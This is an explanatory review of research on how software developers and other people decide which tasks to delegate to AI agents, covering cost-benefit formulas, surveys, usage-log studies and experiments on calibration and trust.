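# How practitioners decide which tasks to delegate to AI

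## What delegating a task to an AI involves and how the choice is studied

Delegating a task to an AI means having an AI system carry it out while the person stays answerable for the result. Software developers, clinicians and analysts now make this choice daily, mostly using rules of thumb about whether they can check and undo the result, how much it could break, and whether asking is worth the effort.

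A developer might get a bug report that customers in one time zone see the wrong delivery date. The developer could trace the fault by hand, which might take an hour, or delegate the task to a coding agent, an AI system that does software work by using tools to edit files and run commands. In this example, the developer delegates it, and the agent searches the code, finds a likely cause and then pauses with an approval request, which asks a person to allow one action before the agent takes it. Here, the action is a command that would rewrite the stored dates of every open order.

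The developer decided whether to hand over the bug based on how likely the agent was to fix it and how long the briefing and checking would take. Whether to allow the command is now a separate decision, which depends on what the command would do to the orders if the diagnosis is wrong. A sensible developer could easily hand over the bug but refuse the command. Even when every action an agent would take is harmless, a task may not be worth handing over if explaining it takes longer than doing it.

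Some members of the public make the same distinction about everyday tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about AI agents. One respondent wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers argue from answers like this that carrying out a task is separate from holding the authority to approve its consequences. Only 8.8% of the answers they coded explicitly kept review or approval for the person, but the question was open-ended and did not mention approval.

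Asking for advice differs from delegating because a bad answer does no damage until somebody acts on it. A developer might ask a chatbot why the dates come out wrong, for example, and then make the repair personally. Wheeler and colleagues point out that much of the older research on trust in automation studied people who received advice and kept the decision, so its findings apply only in part to agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines delegation more broadly, as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, because it also considers agents that delegate to other agents or to people. A developer who delegates the repair hands over only some authority, and still has to explain what happened if the orders go out on the wrong day.

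### Motivation, difficulty, risk and trust

An early academic account of the choice came from Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*. They proposed that four factors explain which tasks people would give to an AI:

- **Motivation:** how much the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or thinks it valuable.
- **Difficulty:** the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task takes, and the person's confidence in a human's ability to do it.
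- **Risk:** whether someone must answer for a failure, how likely an unpredictable situation is to cause one, and how much harm would follow.
- **Trust:** whether the person believes the machine can do the task, whether its actions would serve the person's interests, and how far the person needs it to explain itself.

Lubars and Tan tested the framework on 100 tasks, from reading a bedtime story to diagnosing cancer, by surveying workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each respondent rated one task and chose among four degrees of delegation: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI assists, the AI leads and the person assists, or the AI does everything. They kept 992 responses, about ten per task. Respondents most often wanted the person to lead with the AI assisting, and no task's average response was full automation.

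Belief in the machine's ability had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate: 0.52 when respondents imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking an expert. Respondents were less willing to delegate tasks that they thought needed social skill or creativity. Risk and motivation showed no significant correlation once Lubars and Tan had corrected for the number of tests they ran. Risk may still matter in practice. Respondents had nothing to lose, and Lubars and Tan warn that such an abstract exercise may overstate trust and miss factors that count in real situations. Motivation seemed to matter in particular cases. Respondents saw more risk in scheduling an important business meeting than in reading their child a bedtime story, yet they were more willing to delegate the scheduling (3.0 on the four-point scale) than the story (1.8).

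In a 2026 study by Wheeler and colleagues that used 45 scenarios, trust in the agent was again the strongest predictor of how much of a task respondents would hand over. Each extra point of trust was associated with about half a point more on the five-point delegation scale. The result is solid but not very informative, because people delegate what they expect the AI to do well. It is harder to find out where that expectation comes from and how often it is right.

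The 2019 framework also omits whether a person would notice an error or could undo one. Tomašev and colleagues include both, as verifiability and reversibility, among eleven task characteristics relevant to delegation.

### The costs behind the rules of thumb

The rules of thumb are easier to compare as rough estimates of cost. Delegating pays when

B + C + (1 − p)(dR + (1 − d)H) < T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
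|---|---|---|
| T | cost of doing the task oneself | 60 minutes |
| B | cost of briefing the AI | 5 minutes |
| C | cost of checking the result | 10 minutes |
| p | chance that the result is right | 0.8 |
| d | chance that a check catches an error | 0.9 |
| R | cost of repairing an error that the check catches | 60 minutes |
| H | harm of an error that slips through | 120 or 3,000 minutes |

The person has to brief the AI and check its work every time. With probability 1 − p the result is wrong, and then either the check catches the error and the person has to repair it, or the check misses it and somebody bears the harm. "Can I check it?" is about C and d, which together make up checkability. "Can I undo it?" (reversibility) and "how much could it break?" (blast radius, the number of systems, people or records an error could affect) are mostly about H. Answering "Is it worth asking?" means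 weighing B and C against T. The remaining term, p, is the AI's reliability.

This formula is a reconstruction. No study shows practitioners calculating it, and few would have figures for p or d.

With the values in the table and a harm of 120 minutes spent putting orders right, the expected time for delegation is 5 + 10 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 120) = 28.2 minutes, less than half the hour the developer would spend alone. If an undetected error would instead lead to 3,000 minutes (50 hours) of work, the expected time rises to 85.8 minutes and the developer should fix the bug by hand. But if the project has good automatic tests for its date handling, so that the check catches 99% of errors instead of 90%, the expected time falls to 32.9 minutes, even though an undetected error would do just as much harm. Easy checking can therefore make up for high stakes. A more thorough check may take longer,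 but the developer could spend up to 37 minutes on it before delegation stopped saving time.

By the same arithmetic, a check is hardly worth making at the lower stakes. Accepting the agent's work unseen would take 29 minutes on average, compared with 28.2 with the check. At the higher stakes, accepting the work unseen would take an average of 605 minutes.

The formula simplifies by treating the developer's own work as free of errors and giving no value to enjoying a task or learning from it, which Lubars and Tan's motivation factor would cover. It also measures every harm in minutes, which is acceptable for a muddled order book but much less so for an injured patient.

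In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) published a simpler version of this calculation. They had professionals compare AI output with human work on OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, and estimated the time needed by someone who tries the model once and redoes the task by hand if the output falls short. This is the model's running time, plus the review time, plus the time the task takes by hand multiplied by the chance that the output falls short. The estimate matches the formula above if review catches every failure and repairing the output takes as long as starting again. Review took 109 minutes on average, for tasks that took a professional about seven hours. GPT-5 finished its work 90 times faster than the professionals, but with review and redoing included, the process was only 1.12 times faster. People would have been quicker working without the older GPT-4o.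 Newer models do better, which raises p, but a better model does not by itself make its work quicker to review.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, H in the formula. Experts judged that about 3% of the GPT-5 outputs rated worse than human work would be catastrophic in real use, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis.

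*Management as AI superpower*, an essay in One Useful Thing by the business school professor Ethan Mollick, turns the calculation into advice for managers. Mollick assumes a seven-hour task, an hour to evaluate the AI's work and a 72% chance of success, which is the rate at which the later GPT-5.2 tied with or beat the experts. He arrives at an average saving of three hours. (These figures give about four hours before subtracting the time spent writing the request.) His calculation also leaves out errors that nobody catches.

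The closest published match is a theoretical model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026). It has counterparts for nearly every term above and adds the worker's own chance of getting the task wrong. The worker also chooses how much effort to put into checking, which has diminishing returns. A slight difference in skill at spotting errors can switch the worker's best option between doing the task by hand, delegating without checking, and delegating with checking. The employer and the worker may also lose different amounts from a failure, so a worker who is poor at spotting errors can rationally delegate with little checking and leave the employer worse off.

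Huang and colleagues showed how one might estimate these numbers, using records of a clinician who made diagnoses with and without AI. They inferred that this clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, far below the 90% in the example above. The estimate rests on 38 cases and a difference of one correct answer, so it does little more than illustrate how d could be measured.

Approving a single action takes a simpler calculation. A review is worthwhile when the expected harm of leaving the action unreviewed exceeds the cost of reviewing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also accounts for errors that spread when later actions build on unreviewed ones. The best share of actions to leave unreviewed is then (c − h)/(2βh), where c is the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm of an unreviewed one and β the rate at which errors spread. If h is about a third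 of c, an agent should take 78% of its actions without review. If h is 80% of c, the share drops to 8%, and once h exceeds c it is zero. These figures come from a conceptual model that is not based on data and treats all actions alike. The developer can do better by letting a hundred file searches through and reviewing the one command that rewrites the orders.

### How researchers study the choice

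Interviews reveal people's reasons and the exceptions to their rules, but they involve few people, who usually explain their choices in hindsight. Surveys can show how common a view is, but respondents often judge a described scenario without having to write instructions for the AI or fix its mistakes. Wheeler and colleagues caution that preferences may change once people face real errors and real effort.

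Usage records, the data a product logs about what its users and agents did, capture behaviour on a larger scale than either method can. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Such records leave out the tasks people kept for themselves and reveal little about why they kept them. In this case, the company was also studying its own product. Experiments can separate cause from coincidence because the researcher randomly assigns who may use the AI and for which tasks, but the results are specific to the tasks and tools tested.

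Some studies combine methods. Anthropic's study of its own staff, for example, used a survey, interviews and Claude Code data. Employees reported a 50% gain in productivity.

Self-reports of that sort can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 16 developers who completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% on average, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

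The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026), the research organisation behind the trial, repeated it with newer tools and found that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both margins of error include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason, which the timings alone could not have revealed. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI.

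People's stated rules about risk may also differ from their behaviour. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) logged 73 students working through 16 tasks in a web application, 50 of whom had an AI assistant. They expected the students to use the assistant less for risky operations. Instead, the students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion and 0.25 per update, and the differences between types of operation were not significant. The researchers call the result on risk inconclusive because a count of messages cannot distinguish careful from careless use. A deletion in a test application also presumably had no consequences for the students. About half of the variation in use of the assistant was between individuals, which is a clearer result. Some students used it for many of the tasks and others hardly at all, even in the group told to rely on it as much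 as possible.

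## Which tasks people say they hand over and which they keep

People tend to hand over work that is dull, simple or quick to explain, and keep work they enjoy, want to learn from or find hard to describe. Most of the evidence comes from software developers.

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about how they used Claude, the company's own AI model. Anthropic (2025) published the results as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. The interviewees generally delegated tasks that fitted one of six descriptions:

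- The task was outside what they knew well, but not complicated.
- They could easily check the result.
- The task was well defined, or separate enough from the rest of the project to do on its own.
- The quality of the code did not matter much, as with throwaway research code.
- The task was repetitive or boring.
- Asking Claude would be quicker than doing the work.

On average, employees said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that nobody needs to check the result, while others may have thought it allowed for a light check. Most described working back and forth with Claude and checking what it produced.

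The answers were not anonymous and were about a product made by the respondents' employer. Anthropic also interviewed the first 53 people to respond, who may have been unusually keen. The study is therefore better evidence of how experienced users reason than of how much work other developers could hand over.

### The cost of explaining a task

One Anthropic engineer usually does not use Claude for a task that would take less than ten minutes by hand. Another described a "cold start" problem, in which Claude begins without the engineer's knowledge of the team's code, and supplying it may take longer than doing the task. This discourages experts from delegating in their own field, because they have more to explain and can do the work faster themselves.

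Developers can write standing instructions for the agent so that they don't have to repeat the same explanations for each task. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) found in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* that 18 of the 99 experienced developers they surveyed did this. They ran the survey and also watched 13 developers use agents between August and October 2025.

The survey asked about a recent task and about the kinds of work that respondents preferred to do with and without an agent. The researchers then counted how many responses described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable:

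| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Simple or straightforward | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
| Working with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
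| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |
| High-stakes or private | 0 | 8 |
| Vague or open-ended | 0 | 7 |

To produce these counts, one researcher picked out 189 tasks from the written answers. The team then merged similar tasks and judged whether each respondent thought an agent suited them. The count of 33 to 1 for simple tasks reflects respondents' opinions, not how often agents succeeded at them. Twelve respondents said that agents could not replace human decisions, but others may have agreed without mentioning it, since respondents chose what to write about.

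The researchers emailed 4,141 people who had recently been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. These included projects for Claude Code and other coding agents. Only 6% replied. The researchers deliberately sought people who were positive about AI, so the favourable counts probably overstate enthusiasm among developers in general. This selection also makes the unfavourable counts more striking.

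The counts for defined plans and vague tasks reflect the same rule, since somebody has to turn a vague task into a plan. The developers the team watched gave their agents a median of only 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never ran more than six at once. Some of the effort they saved on writing code therefore went into planning and briefing.

Missing context also helps explain the poor counts for old code and business logic (an organisation's own rules, such as which customers qualify for a refund). One respondent complained that an agent often wrote new code for functions already in the project's core libraries.

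### Difficulty, judgement and taste

Respondents in the San Diego survey mostly agreed about simple and complex work but disagreed about high-level planning. Many who used agents for planning treated them as discussion partners. A developer can use an agent this way to challenge a design and still make the final choice. Eleven responses described agents as suitable for brainstorming and five as unsuitable, while all six that mentioned talking a problem through were favourable.

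Anthropic's staff similarly kept strategic thinking and design decisions that depended on knowledge of the organisation or on "taste", a sense of which workable solution is better. Taste is hard to delegate partly because developers may recognise a good design only when they see it, and so can't fully describe it to the agent beforehand.

### Boredom, enjoyment and learning

Anthropic employees estimated that they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. One engineer said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude, and that they found it easier to start a conversation with Claude than to begin an unappealing task alone.

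They also estimated that 27% of the Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude, including building optional dashboards and fixing minor annoyances. The formula in the previous section compares delegation with doing the task by hand, but the alternative for these tasks was to leave them undone. Delegating them is worthwhile if the result justifies the time spent on briefing and checking and the risk of error, however long the task would have taken a person.

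The link between enjoyment and delegation is more complicated in a larger survey. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers that 860 Microsoft developers gave in July 2025. Respondents rated how valuable and demanding each task was, how accountable they felt for it, and how far they identified with it, meaning how well it matched their interests, expertise and professional self-image. They also reported how open they were to AI support with it and how often they already used AI for it.

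Developers who identified more strongly with a task were slightly less open to AI support but used AI more. Each one-standard-deviation increase in identification was associated with a decrease of 0.09 standard deviations in openness and an increase of 0.15 in use. The researchers attribute this to developers protecting their ownership of such work while using AI to improve at it. For example, 97% of respondents identified with programming and many used AI for it, but one did not want AI to write code because that was the enjoyable part of the job. The survey cannot show whether identifying with a task causes either pattern.

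The wish to learn can also be a reason either to delegate a task or to keep it. Some Anthropic engineers learned faster with Claude because they could try more ideas, while others missed what they used to pick up by reading documentation and code during a difficult repair. One engineer occasionally does a task by hand to stay in practice, even when Claude could certainly do it. Staying in practice also helps with delegated tasks, because developers need programming skill to check an agent's work.

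In the 2026 survey of American adults by Wheeler and colleagues, people wanted to delegate less when they worried that doing so would make life less exciting or fulfilling. Each extra point of worry went with a drop of only 0.08 points on the five-point delegation scale, compared with the increase of about half a point for trust. Having used AI for the same task before went with an increase of 0.16 points. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

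### When the criteria conflict

A task can be both boring and critical. Rewriting the stored dates in the earlier delivery example would be dull, but a mistake could affect every open order. Microsoft's developers face this conflict when they maintain the automated systems that test and release software. In the survey of 860, 93% of those who rated this work considered it valuable, but only 51% identified with it. Respondents wanted AI to take over the drudgery of running systems, as long as it was reliable and a person approved any changes to live systems.

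*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 448 Microsoft developers. These answers almost certainly come from the same 2025 survey as the larger study, because the numbers of invitations, replies and exclusions are identical. The paper classified 1,535 answers about particular tasks by the most autonomy the developer would allow AI. In 74% of them, the developer would at most let AI produce work that took effect only after they approved it. In 10%, AI could go ahead unless the developer stopped it, and in 16%, the developer would accept full automation.

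Developers accepted more AI autonomy in testing, code review and security than in ordinary programming, although mistakes in these areas can be serious. The researchers suggest this is because such work already involves checking. People therefore often delegate boring but critical tasks and approve the results themselves. However, all eight San Diego responses that mentioned high-stakes or private work described it as unsuitable for agents.

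Feeling accountable has different effects depending on what the AI would do. In the survey of 860 developers, respondents used AI somewhat more for tasks they felt accountable for. In the written answers, those who felt more accountable were less willing to let AI produce the work itself. The two findings are compatible if developers write important work themselves and ask AI to check it for mistakes.

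A heavy workload can also outweigh attachment to a task. Developers were more likely to let AI make decisions without approval when the work was demanding, and less likely when they identified with it. One developer who loved coding was prepared to hand it over entirely because there was too much of it.

Anthropic's engineers often delegated unfamiliar tasks that looked simple. One relied on Claude for routine problems with Linux and with Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. But someone who knows little about a subject can't easily judge whether a task in it is simple. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which a less experienced person might have accepted. Other engineers preferred to use Claude on familiar work for this reason.

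The developers observed in the San Diego study checked the agent's work less closely when they were working outside their expertise. Nine developers working within their expertise reviewed every change the agent made. Three working outside it let the agent lead and monitored its decisions and the running program, but did not necessarily read the code. With so few people, this is only suggestive.

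Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, gave developers a similar choice in a survey run from Freie Universität Berlin. Developers could divide the labour with the agent and judge the finished result, or solve the task together with it, which takes continuous attention. Among agent users, 34% leaned towards working together on a familiar change that was easy to check, compared with 78% for an unfamiliar part of a system where mistakes would not be obvious.

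This is a sensible rule, but the question told respondents that the second task was subtle, so their answers don't show how well they can tell subtle tasks from simple ones. A developer who mistakes a subtle task for a simple one would probably choose the first way of working and miss the error.

### How the boundary moved between 2025 and 2026

Several Anthropic engineers began with simple requests and delegated harder ones as their trust grew. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes and later for the daily commute. The engineer likewise first asked Claude for code in an unfamiliar language and now used it for familiar work too.

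The company's usage records show a change in the same direction. Between February and August 2025, the share of its internal Claude Code sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%, and the share that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. Because overall use also grew and changed, these figures do not show that employees handed over design work at the same rate. In interviews, employees said they still kept most design work, though many called the boundary between what they delegate and what they keep a "moving target".

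In the Berlin study, Ververs and colleagues first analysed what four prominent developers wrote in 2025 about working with agents. All four set the goals, made the architectural decisions and took responsibility for the outcome, while their agents did much of the programming. Between August and September 2026, the researchers then asked a broader group who should do each of 19 activities. The table compares some answers from 171 agent users with the position the researchers inferred from the 2025 writings.

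| Activity | Who did it in 2025 | 2026: mainly or only the human | 2026: both equally | 2026: mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | Human | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | Human | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Deciding what counts as evidence that it works | Human | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | Human | 46% | 26% | 28% |
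| Splitting work into chunks a human can review | Human | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | Both | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Writing code and checking it with tests | Agent | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Making throwaway prototypes | Agent | 4% | 12% | 84% |

The clearest changes were in selecting information and splitting up work, which people did themselves in 2025 but now shared with AI. The researchers attribute this to agents' improved planning and handling of context. Both activities are part of briefing, so these improvements probably also make the cold start problem less of an obstacle. Setting the standard for a task and deciding whether the result meets it remained firmly human jobs.

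The comparison is limited because it sets the writings of four experts beside survey answers from different people, whom the researchers recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups. Of the respondents who gave a country, 63% worked in Germany. However, German and other respondents gave similar answers, and one would expect celebrated early adopters to delegate more than ordinary users, so the shift is harder to explain by the choice of people alone.

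Respondents who used agents regularly were also less likely to think that a human should mainly write and test the code (15%, compared with 59% of the 69 respondents who did not). Most regular users (68%) agreed that they let AI tools do more as they gained experience. Yet 58% worried about relying on the tools too much, and heavier users were no less worried.

The Anthropic, Microsoft and San Diego studies all collected their data before November 2025, when, according to Ververs and colleagues, new models made agents considerably more reliable. People may therefore be less likely now to keep a task because it is complex, involves old code or would require them to correct the agent's work. The ratios in the San Diego table reflect opinion in 2025, so they are not a reliable guide to what agents can do now.

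### Refusals that do not rest on ability

Some people would keep a task even if AI could do it perfectly. Mentoring is the clearest example in the Microsoft survey. Developers wanted new colleagues to form relationships with their team, and one pointed out that mentors learn from the work too. They also resisted using AI to communicate with clients and managers, although only 35% identified with that work, compared with 70% for mentoring. This objection seems to be more about the relationship with the other person than about their own professional identity. Many still accepted AI help with drafts and meeting summaries.

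One developer had a different objection to AI mentoring. They expected AI to give new colleagues bad guidance and thought the consequences would be terrible. A sufficiently reliable system could resolve this objection.

Accountability is another reason people keep tasks, and better AI alone may not remove it. One Microsoft developer would not fully delegate the final review of code because approving it "puts my name on it". In the Berlin survey, users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for their agents' mistakes.

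The preferences that Wheeler and colleagues found outside software are harder to classify. On a scale from 0 (no automation) to 4 (the entire task), respondents were most willing to delegate travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51). Workplace tasks scored 1.96. In answers about mental health, 31.8% rejected any automation. But respondents also trusted AI least in that area, so some may have refused because they expected poor support and others because they wanted a human being.

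How often people give personal reasons seems to depend on the question. When Microsoft's researchers asked developers what they did not want AI to handle, the developers often mentioned craft and relationships. Ververs and colleagues asked how developers would like to work with an agent, and only 14 of 154 answers contained a personal preference without a practical justification. Some of those preferences favoured delegation. For example, one developer who had been coding for almost 30 years never wanted to write another line of code.

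Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues warn developers against basing their professional identity on the tasks AI cannot yet do, because each new model would shrink that set of tasks. They recommend basing it on the judgement a role requires, and reserving some entry-level work for junior staff so they can develop that judgement. An employer who followed this advice would keep some simple, well-defined tasks away from AI, even though these are the tasks developers are most willing to delegate.

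## Predicting whether the AI will get a task right

Anyone who delegates a task has to estimate how likely the AI is to get it right (p in the formula above). Calibration is how well a person's confidence in the AI matches how often it is right. If a developer thinks an agent has an 80% chance of fixing each of 50 bugs, and it fixes about 40, the developer is well calibrated.

Calibration alone does not help anyone choose between tasks. If an AI can fix 40 of 50 bugs, a developer who gives each bug an 80% chance of being fixed is right on average, but cannot tell which ten to keep. To choose well, people need to estimate the AI's chance of success on the particular task, which may differ greatly from its general ability. They also need to compare the AI with the person who would otherwise do the work, since an AI that is right 70% of the time is useful to someone who is right half the time.

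An AI's general ability can be a poor guide to how it will do on a particular task, even within one workplace. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, by OpenAI's own figures, agents used in its research succeeded at 79% of checks on the training of new models but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

The estimate needs to be more or less precise depending on the stakes. In the earlier example of the delivery-date bug, where an undetected error does 120 minutes of harm, delegating saves time whenever the agent's chance of success is above 32%. A developer who puts the chance at 60% when it is really 90% still makes the right choice. If the harm were 3,000 minutes, the break-even point would rise to 87%, and a developer who mistook an 80% chance for 90% would delegate a task they should have kept.

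### Generalising from one task to another

People usually try an AI on a few tasks and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks that researchers use to test language models, in subjects from mathematics to law.

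For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. People were more likely to revise their expectations after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%), according to a statistical model fitted to the responses.

People mispredicted an AI's performance when its abilities did not follow a human pattern. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly worked out a football player's position after a series of swaps. Respondents who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

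Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise, and h is the share of the model's use that goes to question x. An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance, but in real use people choose them based on what they believe the model can do. As a result, a more capable model can perform worse in real use than a less capable one.

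Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After trying both, people might use A only for arithmetic and B for all three subjects. If they had a hundred questions in each subject, A would get all 100 of the questions they gave it right, and B would get 200 out of 300.

The researchers then scored eight language models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest if people used a model whenever they thought it had at least a 50% chance of being right, but lowest if they required 99% because mistakes had serious consequences. However, the eight scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also used predicted expectations, not records of which tasks people chose for these models, and all eight models are now obsolete.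 The study is therefore weak evidence that a stronger model is worse for high-stakes work, though it is good evidence that people overgeneralise from right answers.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults what appeared to be one AI for three tasks. In random order, the participants did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

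Participants carried their expectations from one job to the next. Those who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher at the end of a job, on a 100-point scale, rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. The researchers count any carry-over as an error because the jobs were unrelated, so doing well on the pictures was no evidence that the AI would do well on grammar. This standard would be strict outside the experiment, where an AI that does well at one kind of work may well be better than average at another.

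Participants also learned too slowly within each job. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, which gives the ideal way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. After each answer, a person's expectation should change by

(f − m) / (n + t)

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the expectation before that answer, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n is how firmly the person held their initial belief. The researchers estimated n by asking participants how they would react to one right or one wrong answer. Someone who began at 60% with an n of 10 should drop by 5.5 points after an initial error. Participants typically moved about half as far as the rule required, so they were slow to respond even by the standard of their own predictions.

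These beliefs affected what people delegated. An extra ten points of belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while an extra ten points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues call belief in the AI the main driver, but the difference between the two effects is modest. Before seeing any answers, participants who trusted automation more in general already expected the AI to be more accurate, by 8.4 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale.

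### Comparing the AI with oneself

People can know how accurate an AI is and still delegate badly because they misjudge their own ability. For *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers in August 2018 to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible labels for each. The researchers told one group of 154 workers how accurate an image-recognition system was and let them pass any photograph to it. These workers earned the same for a correct answer whether they or the system gave it.

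| Arrangement | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could pass photographs to people | 87.0% |

The improvement from letting people delegate was small enough to be chance. On average, they would have done better by delegating every photograph.

The researchers calculated the last result afterwards by combining the AI's answers with those of 146 people who had classified all the photographs. They used the person's answer whenever the AI estimated its chance of being right at below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This worked because the AI's estimates were informative. They were also accurate overall, since they averaged 76.9% and the AI got 77 photographs right.

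Among the easy photographs, people sensibly delegated the easier ones less often. But they delegated only about 18% of the 41 photographs that fewer than 70% of people working alone got right, and they delegated the harder ones in this group no more or less often than the others.

In a second experiment with 453 people, participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group chose freely what to delegate. The researchers advised another group to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4, and the software applied this rule automatically for a third group. The automatic rule raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over free choice. The advice raised it by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance, and neither group clearly beat the AI working alone.

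Figures from Fügener and colleagues suggest that people have some "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what they know, although the researchers conclude that people lack it. Of the photographs that the free-choice group kept, participants got 43% right when they were least certain and 87% right when they were most certain. They were still wrong about roughly one in eight of the photographs they felt sure of, and people who delegate only when they are uncertain would never pass those to the AI.

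Developers in METR's early-2025 trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years, yet after the trial they still believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Outside experts had been even more optimistic than the developers before the trial. Economists forecast a time saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

This error is hard to correct through experience because a developer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long the fix would have taken by hand. Participants in the grammar and travel experiment, by contrast, saw the right answer after every round.

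METR's February 2026 follow-up has a similar gap. The tasks that developers held back were never timed, so METR could not check whether AI would have helped with them as much as the developers expected. The follow-up therefore shows that developers had strong views about which tasks suited AI, but not how accurate those views were. Models have also improved since then, so its figures are a poor guide to how much time a developer would save today.

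### Why experts get more from a coding agent

An AI's reliability depends partly on who is using it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes the 400,000 Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. On this scale, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they can state exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce.

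In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output. In a typical expert session, it led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts also succeeded more often, though most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
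| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Verified success means Claude judged that the user achieved their goal and found firm evidence of it in the transcript, such as passing tests. Knowing the subject seemed to matter more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

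Experts might do better because they choose more suitable tasks, give better instructions, or notice errors sooner. Task choice is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Anthropic compared sessions matched on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value, and the user's broad occupational group. Experts could still have picked easier tasks within those categories.

Differences in the work seem to explain much of the gap between novices and experts in how many actions the agent took per prompt. Without controls, the number of actions more than doubles from novice to expert. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% from novice to expert.

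The study cannot properly test whether experts give better instructions, because Claude rated users' expertise partly by how precise their directions were. Claude also considered what users asked it to verify, and whether they corrected it or it corrected them. It might therefore have rated some users as novices because their sessions went badly for reasons unrelated to expertise.

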